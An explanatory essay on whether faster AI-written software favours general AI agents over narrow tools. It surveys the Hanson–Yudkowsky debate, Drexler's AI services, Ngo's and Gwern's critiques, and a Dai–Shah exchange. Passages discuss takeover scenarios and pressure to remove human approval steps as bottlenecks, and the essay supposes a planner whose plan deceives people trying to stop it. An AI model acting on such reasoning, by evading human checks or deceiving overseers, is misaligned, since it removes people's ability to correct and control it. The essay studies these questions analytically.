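# Does faster software development give general AI a decisive advantage over narrow tools?

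## What the question means and where it came from

People build AI out of software, and AI systems now write much of the world's new software. This feedback loop matters to a long-running disagreement about what advanced AI will look like. Some researchers expect general systems, which can handle almost any intellectual task, to pull far ahead of everything else. Others expect AI to remain a large collection of specialised products. Faster programming could help both kinds of AI, but the dispute is over whether it helps general systems so much more that whoever controls them gains a lead nobody else can close.

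### The terms

*General AI* means a system that can do most cognitive tasks, or quickly learn to do them, without anyone rebuilding it for each one. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are the nearest everyday example, since the same system can draft a letter of complaint, explain a tax form and plan a week of meals in one conversation. Whether the best of them already qualify depends on the standard used. The business professor Ethan Mollick, in One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, requires a system to be "as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks" that a person can do with a computer. By that standard he rates Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, as "almost" an artificial general intelligence, or AGI. He calls it "jagged" because it still falls well behind people on important parts of many tasks. His standard also leaves out physical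 work and dealing with other people, so a system could meet it and still be unable to do most jobs.

A *narrow tool* is software or an AI model designed for one task or family of tasks, such as an email spam filter or a chess program that can beat any grandmaster but do nothing else. An *AI service*, a term from the engineer K. Eric Drexler, is a system that delivers a bounded result with bounded resources in bounded time. The standard example is translating a web page, where the job ends once the system has produced the translated text. On the online forum LessWrong, such a service is contrasted with an AI that pursues open-ended goals over an unlimited period.

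An *agent* plans and carries out many steps towards a goal without a person approving each one. For example, an agent asked to arrange a weekend away might compare trains, book a room and move a dentist's appointment. A *coding agent* works this way on software, writing, running, testing and revising code. According to Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026), some owners of smart televisions already rely on Anthropic's Claude Code to remove the advertisements.

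### Breadth and independence

Writers on this subject often treat two distinctions as one. Whether a system is general or narrow depends on how many kinds of task it can do, while whether it is an agent or a tool depends on how much it does before a person has to approve. The distinctions are easy to confuse because the word "tool" is used in both, but familiar products show that breadth and independence vary separately.

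| | Waits for a person at each step | Carries out many steps alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One kind of task | Spell checker | Robot vacuum cleaner |
| Most kinds of task | Chat assistant answering questions | The same assistant, told to start a business |

The business example is real. Mollick told Fable 5.2 to launch a business that would earn him at least $20,000 a year for no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. It screened 22 ideas and chose a service that tells equipment salespeople which park and water projects are coming up. It read the public agendas of 201 city and county governments to produce the first issues.

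Even if systems that act alone outcompete systems that wait for approval, it doesn't follow that general systems outcompete narrow ones. Makers of narrow products could give those products more independence, and nobody would need a general system. Broad knowledge doesn't make a system general either. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, points out that a translation system might draw on deep knowledge of psychology, history, chemistry and engineering and still only translate.

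The line between general and narrow also blurs in actual products. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* describes a version of GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's general model, that the company has configured for lawyers, who get a specialised product built on a general model. General systems also help to make narrow ones. The Decoder's *AI coding agents can modernize research software* covers eight projects in which research groups used coding agents to repair, rewrite or replace scientific programs. One result, RustQC, combines 15 separate quality-control programs and cut a run of more than 15 hours to under 15 minutes. Both sides of the debate can claim a case like this, because a general system did much of the work and the result was a better narrow tool.

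General models sometimes compete directly with specialized ones. RoboDojo tests how well an AI can control a simulated two-armed robot. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% on it, up from 27.6% for the previous version, and beat most of the AI systems that engineers had built to control robots.

### What coding agents can do in late 2026

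The best-known yardstick, from the research group METR, is the length of the software tasks a model can complete about half the time, measured by how long a human programmer would need. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that this figure rose from about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, to 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The last estimate is uncertain, ranging from 5 to 66 hours, because Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks. A later model, Claude Mythos Preview, reached about 16 hours, which *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* (Faster, Please!) places at the upper edge of what the test can measure.

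For newer models, single projects give a better idea of what they can do. An Anthropic engineer asked Fable 5.2 to build a prototype operating system from an empty folder. The model split the job among more than 1,000 subagents (agents that take instructions from another agent), which coded, tested and reviewed non-stop for eight days. The resulting system starts up on a laptop and has its own drivers, file storage, windows and login screen. A similar team rewrote the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in a form that a computer can check step by step. Mediasat reports that this took 30 hours, compared with 11 days for an earlier research version of Claude. The model's maker chose both projects as showpieces, and a prototype that boots is still far from a product that millions of people depend on.

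Results on daily work are more mixed. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that in October 2026, working without help, the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, the long computations that produce a model, but only 25% of tasks that involved writing the code that serves models to users. Some of the agents' work looks finished but needs substantial human correction, according to TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. In the scientific software projects, too, agents could not reliably judge whether their results were scientifically correct. People still set the direction, and agents at OpenAI rarely did high-level planning between January and August, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit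 a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026).

### From UberTool to AI services

The question predates coding agents. In November 2008 the economist Robin Hanson, debating the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky on a blog, imagined a company called UberTool. Its staff make tools that help them improve their tools, and they keep the improvements to themselves until their costs are low enough to enter and dominate most industries. Hanson doubted this could work. In posts republished in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), he tested the idea against the case of the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart, whose team built tools to help it build better tools and gave the first public demonstration of a computer mouse in 1968. The team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s without having displaced any competitors. Hanson thought this happened because good tools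 need thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate across a large community of makers and users. Yudkowsky put more weight on how quickly a competitor can use its output to improve itself further, and thought this was why Engelbart had failed where human brains had succeeded.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term *decisive strategic advantage* in his book *Superintelligence* (2014) for a level of technological and other advantages that would allow its holder to achieve complete world domination. A *market advantage* is far smaller, a lead large enough to displace most rival products. Google has held one in web search for two decades and is still subject to taxes and courts. In the discussion under Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), the AI researcher Paul Christiano noted that even a team with a billion-dollar budget that became 10,000 times more productive would still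 account for only a modest fraction of the world's output. The level of technology needed for a decisive strategic advantage also changes over time. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* gives the example of a technology that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 but might not be enough today.

Drexler wrote his 2019 report largely in response to discussions among AI safety researchers, and parts of it address Bostrom's book directly. He agreed that AI would speed up AI research, perhaps explosively, but expected this to produce an ever wider range of services, with agents as one optional kind of product. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson looked back on the 2008 debate and said that most of the value in tools lies in the more specific ones, and that there is no reason to expect intelligence to be different. None of these writers could observe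 today's coding agents, and they argued mostly from history and from how people already developed software.

### The argument as a chain

The case that faster software development will give general AI a decisive advantage needs four claims to be true:

1. AI makes software development much faster.
2. The speed reaches finished products and AI research.
3. The gain goes more to general systems than to narrow ones.
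4. The resulting lead is large and lasting enough to be decisive.

The chain fails if any one of its claims is false. Someone who gives each claim an 80% chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones are, should give the whole chain about a 41% chance. If the chain failed, general AI might still win because of better judgement or lower running costs, for example, but fast programming would not be the reason.

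AI could write code quickly without making development much faster, if programmers spend the time they save explaining what they want and fixing the results. Faster development could also fail to bring finished products out sooner, because people must still review and test the changes and persuade customers to switch. AI research has bottlenecks too. Tasks that are hard to automate take up a larger share of researchers' time as other work gets faster, and Help Net Security names computing power as another possible constraint.

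The answer depends on whether faster software development speeds up work on products, AI research or both. Faster product development could be enough to win a market. World domination in Bostrom's sense is hard to picture unless AI speeds up the development of better AI, so that an early lead keeps growing.

Even if the gain in speed is real, it might not favour general systems, because a firm that sells spam filters can use the same coding agents as a firm building general AI. Drexler accepts the acceleration but rejects the argument, because he thinks no one needs a general agent to exploit it.

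General AI could open a wide lead and then lose it within months. During the 2008 debate, Hanson listed conditions that affect how far the best competitor finishes ahead of the rest. The gap widens when earlier wins make the next one easier, or when quality depends on a few crucial design choices. It narrows when rivals can learn about and copy each other's work, or when firms need inputs from one another, since part of the winner's gain then goes to its suppliers.

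## The case that fast development favours general AI

People who expect general AI to win can accept that a specialised program is often better at its own job. They argue that a general system can write that program for itself or manage without it, while no narrow tool can build a general system or do all of its work. Some of their arguments concern breadth and others concern independence, but the independence arguments favour general AI only if narrow products can't become independent too.

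Suppose a company is about to launch a folding electric bicycle. It has to forecast demand, set a price, write advertisements, order stock and answer complaints. It could hand the whole launch to a general AI, or use a separate narrow tool for each job and have people pass work between the tools.

### The argument from speed

A general system that writes software well can build a narrow tool whenever it needs one. During the launch, it could write its own demand forecaster, run it and then move on to the advertisements. The forecaster only predicts sales, so it can't write software or advertisements. The general system can therefore use any narrow tool it is able to write, limited only by the time and cost of writing it, and faster development reduces both.

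Suppose a specialised forecaster takes one minute per forecast, while a general system without one takes ten. If the general system spends 90 minutes writing an equally good forecaster, it recovers that time after ten forecasts. If it spends only nine minutes, it recovers the time after one forecast.

This argument is reconstructed from several writers who were mostly discussing the nature of intelligence or AI safety, not competition between products. Yudkowsky came close to it in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012). Holden Karnofsky, of the charity evaluator GiveWell, had suggested building advanced AI as a tool like Google Maps, which recommends a route and leaves the driving to the user. Yudkowsky replied with the example of the Rubik's Cube. Computer scientists took about 30 years to produce a program that solves any position in 20 moves or fewer, which no human brain can do unaided.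 They succeeded by working out the puzzle's deep structure and writing code that used a better method than their own intuition. Yudkowsky concluded that a planner that could beat humanity at such problems would have to do original computer science and write its own code.

*General intelligence*, a reference article on the website GreaterWrong, goes further, suggesting that an AI able to rewrite its own code might give itself specialised algorithms for programming, whereas human programmers rely on brains that evolved for other purposes. According to *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's summary of one of Bostrom's chapters, he distinguishes the tasks a system can do directly from those it can do by first building something else. Very fast minds, large groups of lesser minds and minds of higher quality differ in what they do well, but each could eventually produce the others, so indirectly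 they can all do the same tasks. A single general system therefore has less of an advantage than it first seems to, since a large group of cooperating services could also build whatever the group lacked.

The most damaging objection is that a narrow tool doesn't need to build anything, because its maker can. The firm that sells a forecaster can briefly rent the same coding agent. Drexler's report counts developing new services among the services AI can offer. The firm could order a forecaster from such a service, which would stop work once it had delivered one. If everyone can buy the general system's programming, its maker need not end up with better products than the forecaster's maker, even though the general system can build more than the forecaster can.

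Faster software development would matter more if a developer kept its best coding system to itself, as Hanson's imaginary company UberTool did with its tools. When Hanson and Yudkowsky debated the case, Yudkowsky wasn't persuaded that fast toolmaking alone would let such a company take over most industries. He said it would need something on the scale of the invention of animal or human brains.

Some advantages can't be gained by writing software. *General intelligence* gives an extreme example based on a hash, a string that is easy to compute from a text but practically impossible to reverse. A trivial program that already holds the text can identify it from its hash, while a far more intelligent system without the text can't. Private business data can give a similar but smaller advantage. A company with ten years of bicycle sales records may forecast sales better than an outsider with better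 programmers.

### Dividing the work

After several months of conversations with Drexler, the AI researcher Richard Ngo replied to him in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019). Ngo was broadly sympathetic to the idea that services would replace people in most cognitively difficult jobs well before anyone built one system that was superhuman at nearly everything. For instance, a system might learn from court documents to imitate lawyers well enough to replace most of them, without understanding law as they do. But he disagreed with Drexler about what would happen after that.

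He argued that many complex tasks don't split into separate parts. His example was the essay he was writing. He had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind, revise that impression as he wrote, and draw on broad background knowledge. He couldn't see how one service would understand the ideas while another wrote the prose. The bicycle launch has the same problem. If the advertisements present the bicycle as a luxury, that changes the right price, the number to order and the sort of complaints to expect.

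Ngo objected to a design in which people must specify, or at least understand, what each part of an AI does and how it connects to the rest, though he didn't deny that a capable AI might have parts. He wrote that even on the fairly simple tasks of 2019, training a whole system together was outperforming other approaches, because people don't know enough about good reasoning to design its components.

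Companies routinely divide launches among departments, but this doesn't show that narrow tools could do the same. Departments consist of people, whose general intelligence lets them read each other's emails and notice problems that nobody asked them to look for. Ngo's argument also applies to some jobs more than others. For example, translating the bicycle's manual into six languages is easier to separate from the rest of the launch than deciding who the bicycle is for.

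He next argued that people use mostly the same mental faculties for most of what they do. If many services need similar faculties, combining the services in one system is likely to be more efficient than building each faculty many times. Writing an advertisement and answering an angry customer, for example, both require a sense of how a stranger will read a sentence. *General intelligence* suggests that people tend to underestimate such overlaps. An ancient Greek who knew nothing about brains would have thought that a ship's captain and a smith did entirely different work, although both plan in nested steps and correct their movements as they go. The article also concedes that some tasks have specialised solutions, since programs reached superhuman play at Go without general AI.

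The record since 2019 is more favourable to Ngo than he came to expect. That year *Book Review*, on the blog Slate Star Codex, noted that Google Translate and AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, were two different AIs, and said there was no reason to write one that did both jobs. When Ngo and Yudkowsky debated AI risk in 2021, Ngo noted that systems of very limited generality had succeeded at chess, Go, the video game StarCraft and protein folding. He expected this pattern to continue until after AI was superhuman at programming, proving theorems and many white-collar jobs. The pattern has already broken down in programming and mathematics. The model that Mollick asked to start a business also built a prototype operating system and put the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into checkable form.

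Even so, tools with the same faculties can be separate products. OpenAI's version of GPT-6.2 Astra for lawyers has the faculties of a general model but is sold to one profession. One company could sell twenty narrow tools built on the same model, and the buyer of the bicycle forecaster might never know that the others share it. Ngo's argument supports general models more strongly than it supports one general system doing all the work.

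### Picking up new tasks

If a video of one of the bicycles folding up under its rider spread online in the second week of the launch, by that evening the company would need a safety investigation, a public statement and a refund plan. It would have no tool for any of them, but a general system could start immediately. Ngo thought a system that picked up new tasks as quickly as people do would be more efficient because nobody would have to keep retraining it. He added that such a system would be the sort of AGI that people usually worry about, and no longer a service in Drexler's sense.

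Fast software development weakens the retraining argument, because not needing a new tool is a smaller advantage when one takes minutes to make rather than months. The argument from speed depends on new tools being quick to make, so the more strongly it applies to a task, the less the retraining argument does. The difficulty of working out what to build remains. A coding service could produce a refund system in ten minutes, but somebody must first realise that telling customers to stop riding matters more than refunds.

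Ngo's conclusion that a quick learner stops being a service is also too strong, because learning quickly makes a system more general without making it an agent. A chat assistant can learn a company's complaints procedure from a few pages of instructions, without retraining, then draft one reply and stop.

### Removing the people who check

Ngo expected strong pressure to remove human checkpoints from AI services because they slow the work down. He argued that a company has no reason to keep a chief executive who can't improve on one AI's strategic advice or on another AI's way of carrying it out. Without the executive, the narrow systems would merge into a single agent that makes decisions and acts on them, perhaps with a goal as open-ended as maximising shareholder value. Ngo reported that Drexler agreed this would be dangerous.

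The independent researcher Gwern makes a similar case in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. His "Tool AI" is not a narrow tool. It is any AI, however broad, that only gives information and leaves people to approve and carry out every action. His first reason for expecting agents to win is that they are better at acting, and he explains it with Amdahl's law, a rule from computing. Speeding up one step of a process helps less and less as the remaining steps come to dominate the total time. If human approval accounts for a fraction *h* of the time, and AI makes everything else *k* times faster, the whole process becomes

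1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*)/*k*)

times faster. However large *k* grows, the result never exceeds 1/*h*. In Gwern's example, a person who accounts for half the delay in a trading system limits any improvement to a doubling.

Faster software adds to the pressure for agents by making human approval a larger share of the delay. Suppose the bicycle company takes ten hours to change a price, including one hour for a manager's approval. If AI does the other nine hours' work 100 times faster, the change takes about 1.09 hours, and the approval's share of that time rises from 10% to 92%. Removing the approval step would then make the process another 12 times faster.

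The people who build agents report the same pressure. Alexander Embiricos, who leads product development for OpenAI's coding agent Codex, said that the speed at which people type prompts and check results is an underappreciated limit on progress towards AGI, according to Dataconomy's *OpenAI exec says your typing speed is the main bottleneck to AGI* (2025). He has a commercial interest in this claim. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, says that laboratories try to build agents because users want them and investors are excited by them.

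Gwern also argues that human checks can lower quality. In "advanced chess", where people play with a computer's help, players once improved the results a good deal by choosing among the program's suggested moves. From around 2007, human mistakes, including slips of the mouse, increasingly decided games.

A launch is less like chess or trading than this argument requires. A chess program has the rules and the full position, whereas a pricing system may have no information that a rival is about to close. Trading firms can lose money in the time a person takes to react, but a bicycle company loses little if a price changes an hour late. It could lose a lot if a faulty program priced the bicycle at $9. The manager could also approve a range of prices once and let the system set prices within it. Gwern accepts that regulation, unusual situations and fear of disaster may slow or stop the adoption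 of agents, though he thinks there will always be pressure to adopt them.

Software doesn't have to be general AI to act without human approval. High-frequency trading programs are extremely narrow, and they place orders on their own. Yudkowsky made a related point against Karnofsky in 2012, that most software already acts without first offering suggestions. A car, for example, changes its fuel mix without any input from the driver.

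*Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), a study for the research organisation RAND, estimates the value of AI agents by simulating two economies from 2025 to 2045. In "Tool World" AI only makes people more productive, while in "Agent World" it can replace workers and copy itself. Agent World grew faster by an average of 3.8 percentage points a year, with a median of 2.6. As Sytsma acknowledges, much of that gap comes from the design of the model, in which the growth of the human population limits Tool World but not Agent World. He also assumed that the agents would be safe. The AI in Tool World is narrow and supervised, while the AI in Agent World is general and autonomous, so the comparison can't show which difference matters.

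In his simulations, growth advantages of 25 points or more by 2045 appeared when AI agents made up at least 90% of the research workforce, while partial replacement brought much smaller gains. This bears on checkpoints because Amdahl's law would predict the same pattern if the last human steps delay all the others.

### Combining services

Taking people out of the launch does favour general AI in one way. With narrow tools, people carry information from one tool to the next and decide what to do when the sales forecast and the advertising plan conflict. Without those people, some system has to do that work, and it needs to understand the whole launch.

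Ngo turned this into a dilemma for Drexler, arguing that powerful services are hard to make safe one by one, while weak services are hard to combine into anything that can compete with a unified agent. A tool that only corrects the grammar of advertisements is easy to check, but somebody else must do nearly all the thinking. A service that plans the launch for six months and directs every other tool leaves little to combine, but it has most of the breadth and reach of the general AI it replaces. Ngo doubted that limits on time or resources would restrain such a service much, because it would need superhuman planning ability, wide knowledge and long periods of operation.

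Only the problem with weak services is relevant to competition. A company that didn't care about safety could use powerful services instead of combining many weak ones. Drexler never claimed that services would prevent dangerous agents from appearing. Four years after his report, he wrote in *"Reframing Superintelligence" + LLMs + 4 years* that, under his model, such agents could emerge "with relative ease".

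The best reply to the dilemma is to divide the overseer into separate services too. One service could spend an hour drafting a launch plan and then stop. Another could read the plan, carry out the next step and stop. Together they might run the launch, though neither would pursue a goal for six months. Ngo foresaw this reply and thought the real disagreement would then be over whether such a divided system could compete.

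Coding agents now offer some evidence against Ngo's view that very large tasks resist division. Fable 5.2 divided the work on its prototype operating system into limited pieces for subagents, without people designing every connection. But a general model chose the pieces, which supports his view that combining them takes broad understanding.

### Learning by acting

Gwern's second reason is that agents become more intelligent than tools, because a system that can act can also choose how it learns. It can pick the most informative examples, spend longer on hard problems, run experiments and help design its successor. AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves in records of human games, then rose from professional to superhuman strength by playing against itself, which let it explore positions that were not in those records.

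The bicycle example shows how large the gain can be. Suppose every customer will pay up to the same unknown amount between $0 and $1,000. A system that learns from randomly chosen prices needs roughly 1,000 of them to find that amount to the nearest dollar. A system that chooses its own tests can try $500, see whether anyone buys, and keep halving the range, which takes about ten tests. Real customers differ, so the gain would be smaller. Gwern cites theoretical results of this kind, in which the number of examples needed grows with the logarithm of the desired precision instead of in proportion to it.

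Gwern adds a short proof that an agent can perform at least as well as a tool. An agent can always choose only to answer questions, which makes it as good as a tool, and it performs better where acting helps. The argument from speed is similar, because a general system can always fall back on writing the narrow tool. Both arguments leave out the disadvantages of having more options. Gwern's proof assumes, among other things, that the agent has enough data to learn when not to act. He also concedes that agents are harder to build, can need much more computation to train and may learn less from each example, though he expects them to perform better in the end.

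Much of his evidence has little to do with independence in the everyday sense. His "actions" include a neural network giving more weight to part of a sentence or computing for longer on a difficult image. A translation program can do both and still wait for a person before sending anything. The real agents among his examples are often narrow, such as AlphaGo, which learned by acting but could only play Go.

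Faster software development favours general AI more strongly when agents are improving AI itself. Ngo expected unified agents to eventually overtake collections of services, partly because they would pursue self-improvement harder. If faster coding also speeds up AI research, even a small early difference could grow. However, people can also use services to improve AI, as Drexler expected them to.

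Learning by acting also depends on how quickly feedback arrives. A coding agent can run a test and see the result in seconds, and AlphaGo could play itself millions of times. Ngo pointed out in his 2021 exchange with Yudkowsky that long-term feedback from the real world arrives very slowly. A bicycle company may wait months to learn whether customers recommend its product to their friends, and writing the software faster doesn't shorten the wait.

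## The case that fast development favours specialised tools

People who expect specialised tools to win can accept that AI makes software development much faster. They argue that if new software takes minutes to build, a company that suddenly needs a refund system can order one, and it doesn't matter that the system can do nothing else. Drexler's 2019 report makes this argument most fully, and Hanson reached a similar conclusion from the history of technology.

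### Automating development piece by piece

Drexler starts from how people already make AI. Researchers discover general methods, and developers combine these methods with existing components, train the result on data for a particular task, measure its performance and revise it. These are different jobs, so specialised tools can take them over one at a time. One program might clean the training data while another searches for better designs and a third tests the finished system. People would gradually move from technical work to describing what they want and judging the results.

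A better tool for designing AI helps people make the next such tool, but no system has to rewrite itself, just as a workshop can use its lathes to make parts for better lathes. Peter McCluskey, a blogger whom Hanson quotes in *How Lumpy AI Services?* (2019), noticed that Drexler had taken the same approach in his earlier work on nanotechnology, replacing tiny robots that copy themselves with something closer to an ordinary factory.

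Drexler also argues that developers could use a self-improving AI for ordinary development before it became dangerous. In the classic AI takeover scenario, a system improves itself until it is capable enough to seize control. Such a system must be good at developing AI before it is good at making and carrying out plans for the whole world. Its makers would also know how to use it, because they would have worked with weaker versions. Drexler sees no compelling reason for them to seal it up and let it improve itself instead, since developers generally prefer parts they can test separately.

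Events so far fit the timing claim better than the claim about specialised tools. OpenAI's agents, which run on general models, already monitor training runs and write code while people choose the direction of research. Companies have divided the work much as Drexler expected, but they use the same kind of system for many of the tasks.

Once AI can do most development work, people can order new services as they need them. Developing each service involves working out its purpose, designing and building it, testing it, putting it into use and upgrading it in response to feedback. No single service needs every ability, as long as the collection can reliably add the abilities it lacks. Drexler calls such a collection "comprehensive AI services" and says that "comprehensive" here means effectively the same as "general" in "artificial general intelligence".

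Drexler concludes that a general agent would add little. People usually expect someone to build one either because self-improving AI might turn into a general agent almost unavoidably or because the agent might be too valuable to resist. Drexler answers that AI can improve without any agent improving itself. He adds that people value AI for what it does, such as driving a car or proving a theorem, and services could do the same things. He also doesn't think a general agent would be simpler, because whatever allows it to learn a new task must do the work of a whole development department, and putting that work inside one system only hides it.

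Part of this is true by definition. If a collection of tools covers every task, a general agent can't perform a task outside it. But the collection might still cost more, work more slowly or produce worse results than the agent. Drexler accepts that a critic could reject the whole model as unworkable, and Ngo raises this kind of doubt when he objects that many complex jobs don't split into separate parts.

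Drexler argues on grounds of cost and quality that a developer who optimises a system for one task will remove whatever doesn't help with it, because spare abilities use up memory and computing time. The argument is strongest for tasks that need little outside knowledge. A specialised product that needs broad knowledge, such as a good translation system, may keep much of it even under competition.

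### Generality in the process, not the product

Drexler places the generality of AI in the development process, which can produce a system for any task, even though each system does only its own. Similarly, a printing press can print any book, though each book contains only one text.

This is possible because AI separates learning from doing, which go together in people. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, a later summary of his thinking, Drexler observes that we call children intelligent for what they can learn and adults for what they can do. Someone who learns to cook keeps learning in the kitchen, but a developer can train an AI system, stop its learning and release copies that do tasks without learning any further.

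How well this arrangement competes depends on how long development takes. Suppose a company meets a new kind of task once a month, and each task needs its own tool. By Little's law, a result from queueing theory, the average number of tasks waiting equals their arrival rate multiplied by their average wait. If a tool takes three months to build, an average of three tasks are waiting at any moment, and a general system that could start on them immediately would be a great help. If a tool takes an hour, the year's tasks wait for a total of 12 hours. Drexler doesn't make this calculation, but it shows how much his side could gain from faster development.

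The forum post *Is There a Sound Argument for Generality in AI?* (2025) asks whether generality is anything more than a bundle of specific capabilities. It proposes a "subtraction test", which asks whether anything of value would be missing if we had every ability people expect from AGI, but in separate narrow models. The post concludes that most arguments for generality are really arguments for particular abilities, such as adapting to new situations or applying lessons from one subject to another.

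Adaptability is an odd item for such a list, because a system with enough of it can acquire the others. The test also assumes that someone can write the list in advance, but the bicycle company would not have thought to include a refund plan before the video appeared. Drexler could answer by adding a development service to the list, and the main remaining gap would then be the time it takes to build each new tool.

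The post describes a case in which generality would matter. It compares a system that has 1,000 separate abilities with one that has only 100 but can extend each of them to slightly unfamiliar tasks. If the second system can keep extending its abilities, it might go from forecasting bicycle sales to forecasting demand for spare parts, and then to planning a network of repair shops. If it fails after a step or two, the 1,000 abilities may be worth more. Faster development helps the system with 1,000, because someone can build another ability when a customer needs it.

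Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, also want to replace AGI as the goal of AI research. Their alternative is a system that can adapt to outperform people at anything people do, and can also learn useful tasks that people can't do. They would measure it by how quickly it learns new skills. They expect specialists to get the best results, and their main example is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. They think an AI that also had to fold laundry would probably be worse at predicting those shapes.

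Goldfeder and colleagues support this with the "no free lunch" theorem, which implies that no single learning method is best for every problem. They also cite "negative transfer", in which training a system on one task makes it worse at another because the two compete for the same capacity. But the theorem covers every problem that can be defined mathematically, including meaningless patterns that nobody would pay to predict. The tasks people do pay for have a lot in common, and Goldfeder and colleagues accept that learning related tasks together can help and that a broad system might match a specialist by specialising internally. Some large models already do this by sending each query through only part of the network, and the customer still buys one general product.

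Most people would call a system general if it could quickly learn almost any task, however specialised each of its skills became. The goal of building such a system is therefore less opposed to general AI than it sounds.

### Specific tools and small innovations

Hanson bases his claim that specific tools hold most of the value on what tools have been worth in the past. In his interview with AI Impacts, he said that this pattern holds in industry, in education and even in the advantages some nations have over others.

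Suppose an industry's general tools are worth $10 billion in total, and its 9,000 specialised tools are worth $10 million each, or $90 billion in total. Improving every tool by 20% would add $2 billion to the value of the general tools and $18 billion to that of the specialised ones, so a developer who improved only the general tools would miss most of the gain.

It is hard to say which tool the money came from, though. A hairdresser's booking system is specific, but it would be worthless without computers and electricity, which are among the most general tools. If a general AI model becomes a component of thousands of specific products, its owner might collect part of the value of each product.

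Hanson also argued that innovation is rarely "lumpy", meaning that most progress comes from many small improvements rather than a few large ones. One of his examples is the best available locomotive, whose performance has risen fairly smoothly since about 1800, with the biggest jumps making up a small part of the total rise. Academic citations follow a similar pattern, as the most cited papers receive a relatively small share of all citations, in mathematics as much as in other fields. If AI advances in the same way, one discovery is unlikely to put a developer far ahead of everyone else.

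*How Lumpy AI Services?* distinguishes Hanson's claim, about how much progress arrives at once, from Drexler's, about how many tasks belong together in one product. Either could be true without the other. Small innovations may keep the leader's advantage small, but the leading product can still be general. Smartphones improved through thousands of small innovations from many firms, yet one device replaced the camera, the road map and the alarm clock. Conversely, a new vaccine can be a huge advance and still protect against only one disease.

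Recent AI has developed more like the smartphone. Over a series of releases, models have become able to finish longer software tasks, and rival companies sell models that do many of the same things. Both trends roughly fit Hanson's view of innovation. But a single model can now write software, translate and draft contracts, so one product covers far more tasks than Drexler expected.

Hanson's forecast of when AI would match people fared worse. In 2019 he thought it was at least a century away, but by late 2026 Mollick was calling one model "almost" an AGI. Hanson had said he might change his mind about intelligence if he saw single innovations that greatly improved a system's performance. Training big networks to predict text is a strong candidate for such an innovation, although turning those networks into useful products took many smaller improvements.

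Hanson also compares general AI with the giant firms that Karl Marx and Friedrich Engels expected to take over each industry. Economists explain the size of firms partly by whether they make things or buy them. A firm tends to make whatever it must coordinate closely with its main decisions or can't easily specify in a contract, and it does better to buy the rest. For the bicycle launch, this suggests keeping the price and the advertisements in one system but buying the translation of the manual. Hanson thought critics of Drexler were repeating an old mistake by overestimating how easily people can build very large unified systems.

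The analogy is useful, but firms face limits that AI may not, such as how many people one manager can supervise. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, point out that AI agents can exchange information very quickly and may be copies of one model, so they may need fewer layers of management. That could let a unified system grow much larger than a human firm. It could also make services from many suppliers easier to combine.

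### Building a general agent out of services

Even if services could do everything a general agent could, someone might build the agent anyway. The computer engineer Wei Dai raised this problem in an online discussion with Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who had summarised Drexler's report.

Drexler argued that general agents need not threaten the world's stability, because powerful services would arrive first. Responsible people could then use the services to build strong defences during a period of "unopposed preparation". Dai questioned whether there would be such a period, since as soon as the services were good enough, someone could connect them into a general agent or use them to design one. Anyone who thought the agent might let them take over the world would have a strong reason to hurry.

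Shah thought Drexler would answer that services could do any task the agent could, so building the agent would bring little advantage. Shah himself disagreed, because unified agents seemed to work better. Dai replied that such an answer wouldn't fit Drexler's report. If a general agent were no more capable than the services, then police and armies could deal with it using services of their own, and Drexler would not have needed to discuss special defences at length.

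Shah then suggested that general agents might be harder to build, because the training methods of the time produced systems that aimed at results over a limited period, and it wasn't clear how to get one that planned far ahead. He thought joining limited services together wouldn't create long-term aims, and gave the example of the division already suggested for the bicycle launch, between a one-hour planner and a service that carries out the next step. Dai answered that Drexler's own services included long-term strategic planning, and that a planner that worked for only an hour could still produce a terrible plan. If someone asked it to cure cancer, its plan might include deceiving the people who would try to stop it.

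Shah conceded that he had "definitely said the wrong thing". He now said that the plan could contain dangerous aims even if the service that wrote it had none. He felt this made the problem easier to handle but couldn't really say why. A person could read the plan and reject it, but Dai was imagining someone in too much of a hurry to include that check. Shah agreed that the issue was an important crux and that Drexler's arguments weren't strong enough to persuade everyone. In the sections Shah thought most relevant, Dai found reasons to expect general agents no earlier than services, but very little reason to expect a long gap between them.

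Drexler wrote that general agents "offer no compelling value", but he also expected services to make them easier to build, and he thought someone probably would build one unless others actively prevented it. Later events support Dai's view that people would bother to build them. Companies connected models to tools and let them carry out long plans, and by late 2026 Mollick could ask one to start a business. But if anyone can assemble a general agent from services on sale, the first builder's rivals can too. Dai's objection therefore weakens Drexler's case for a safe period of preparation more than it strengthens the case for a lasting lead.

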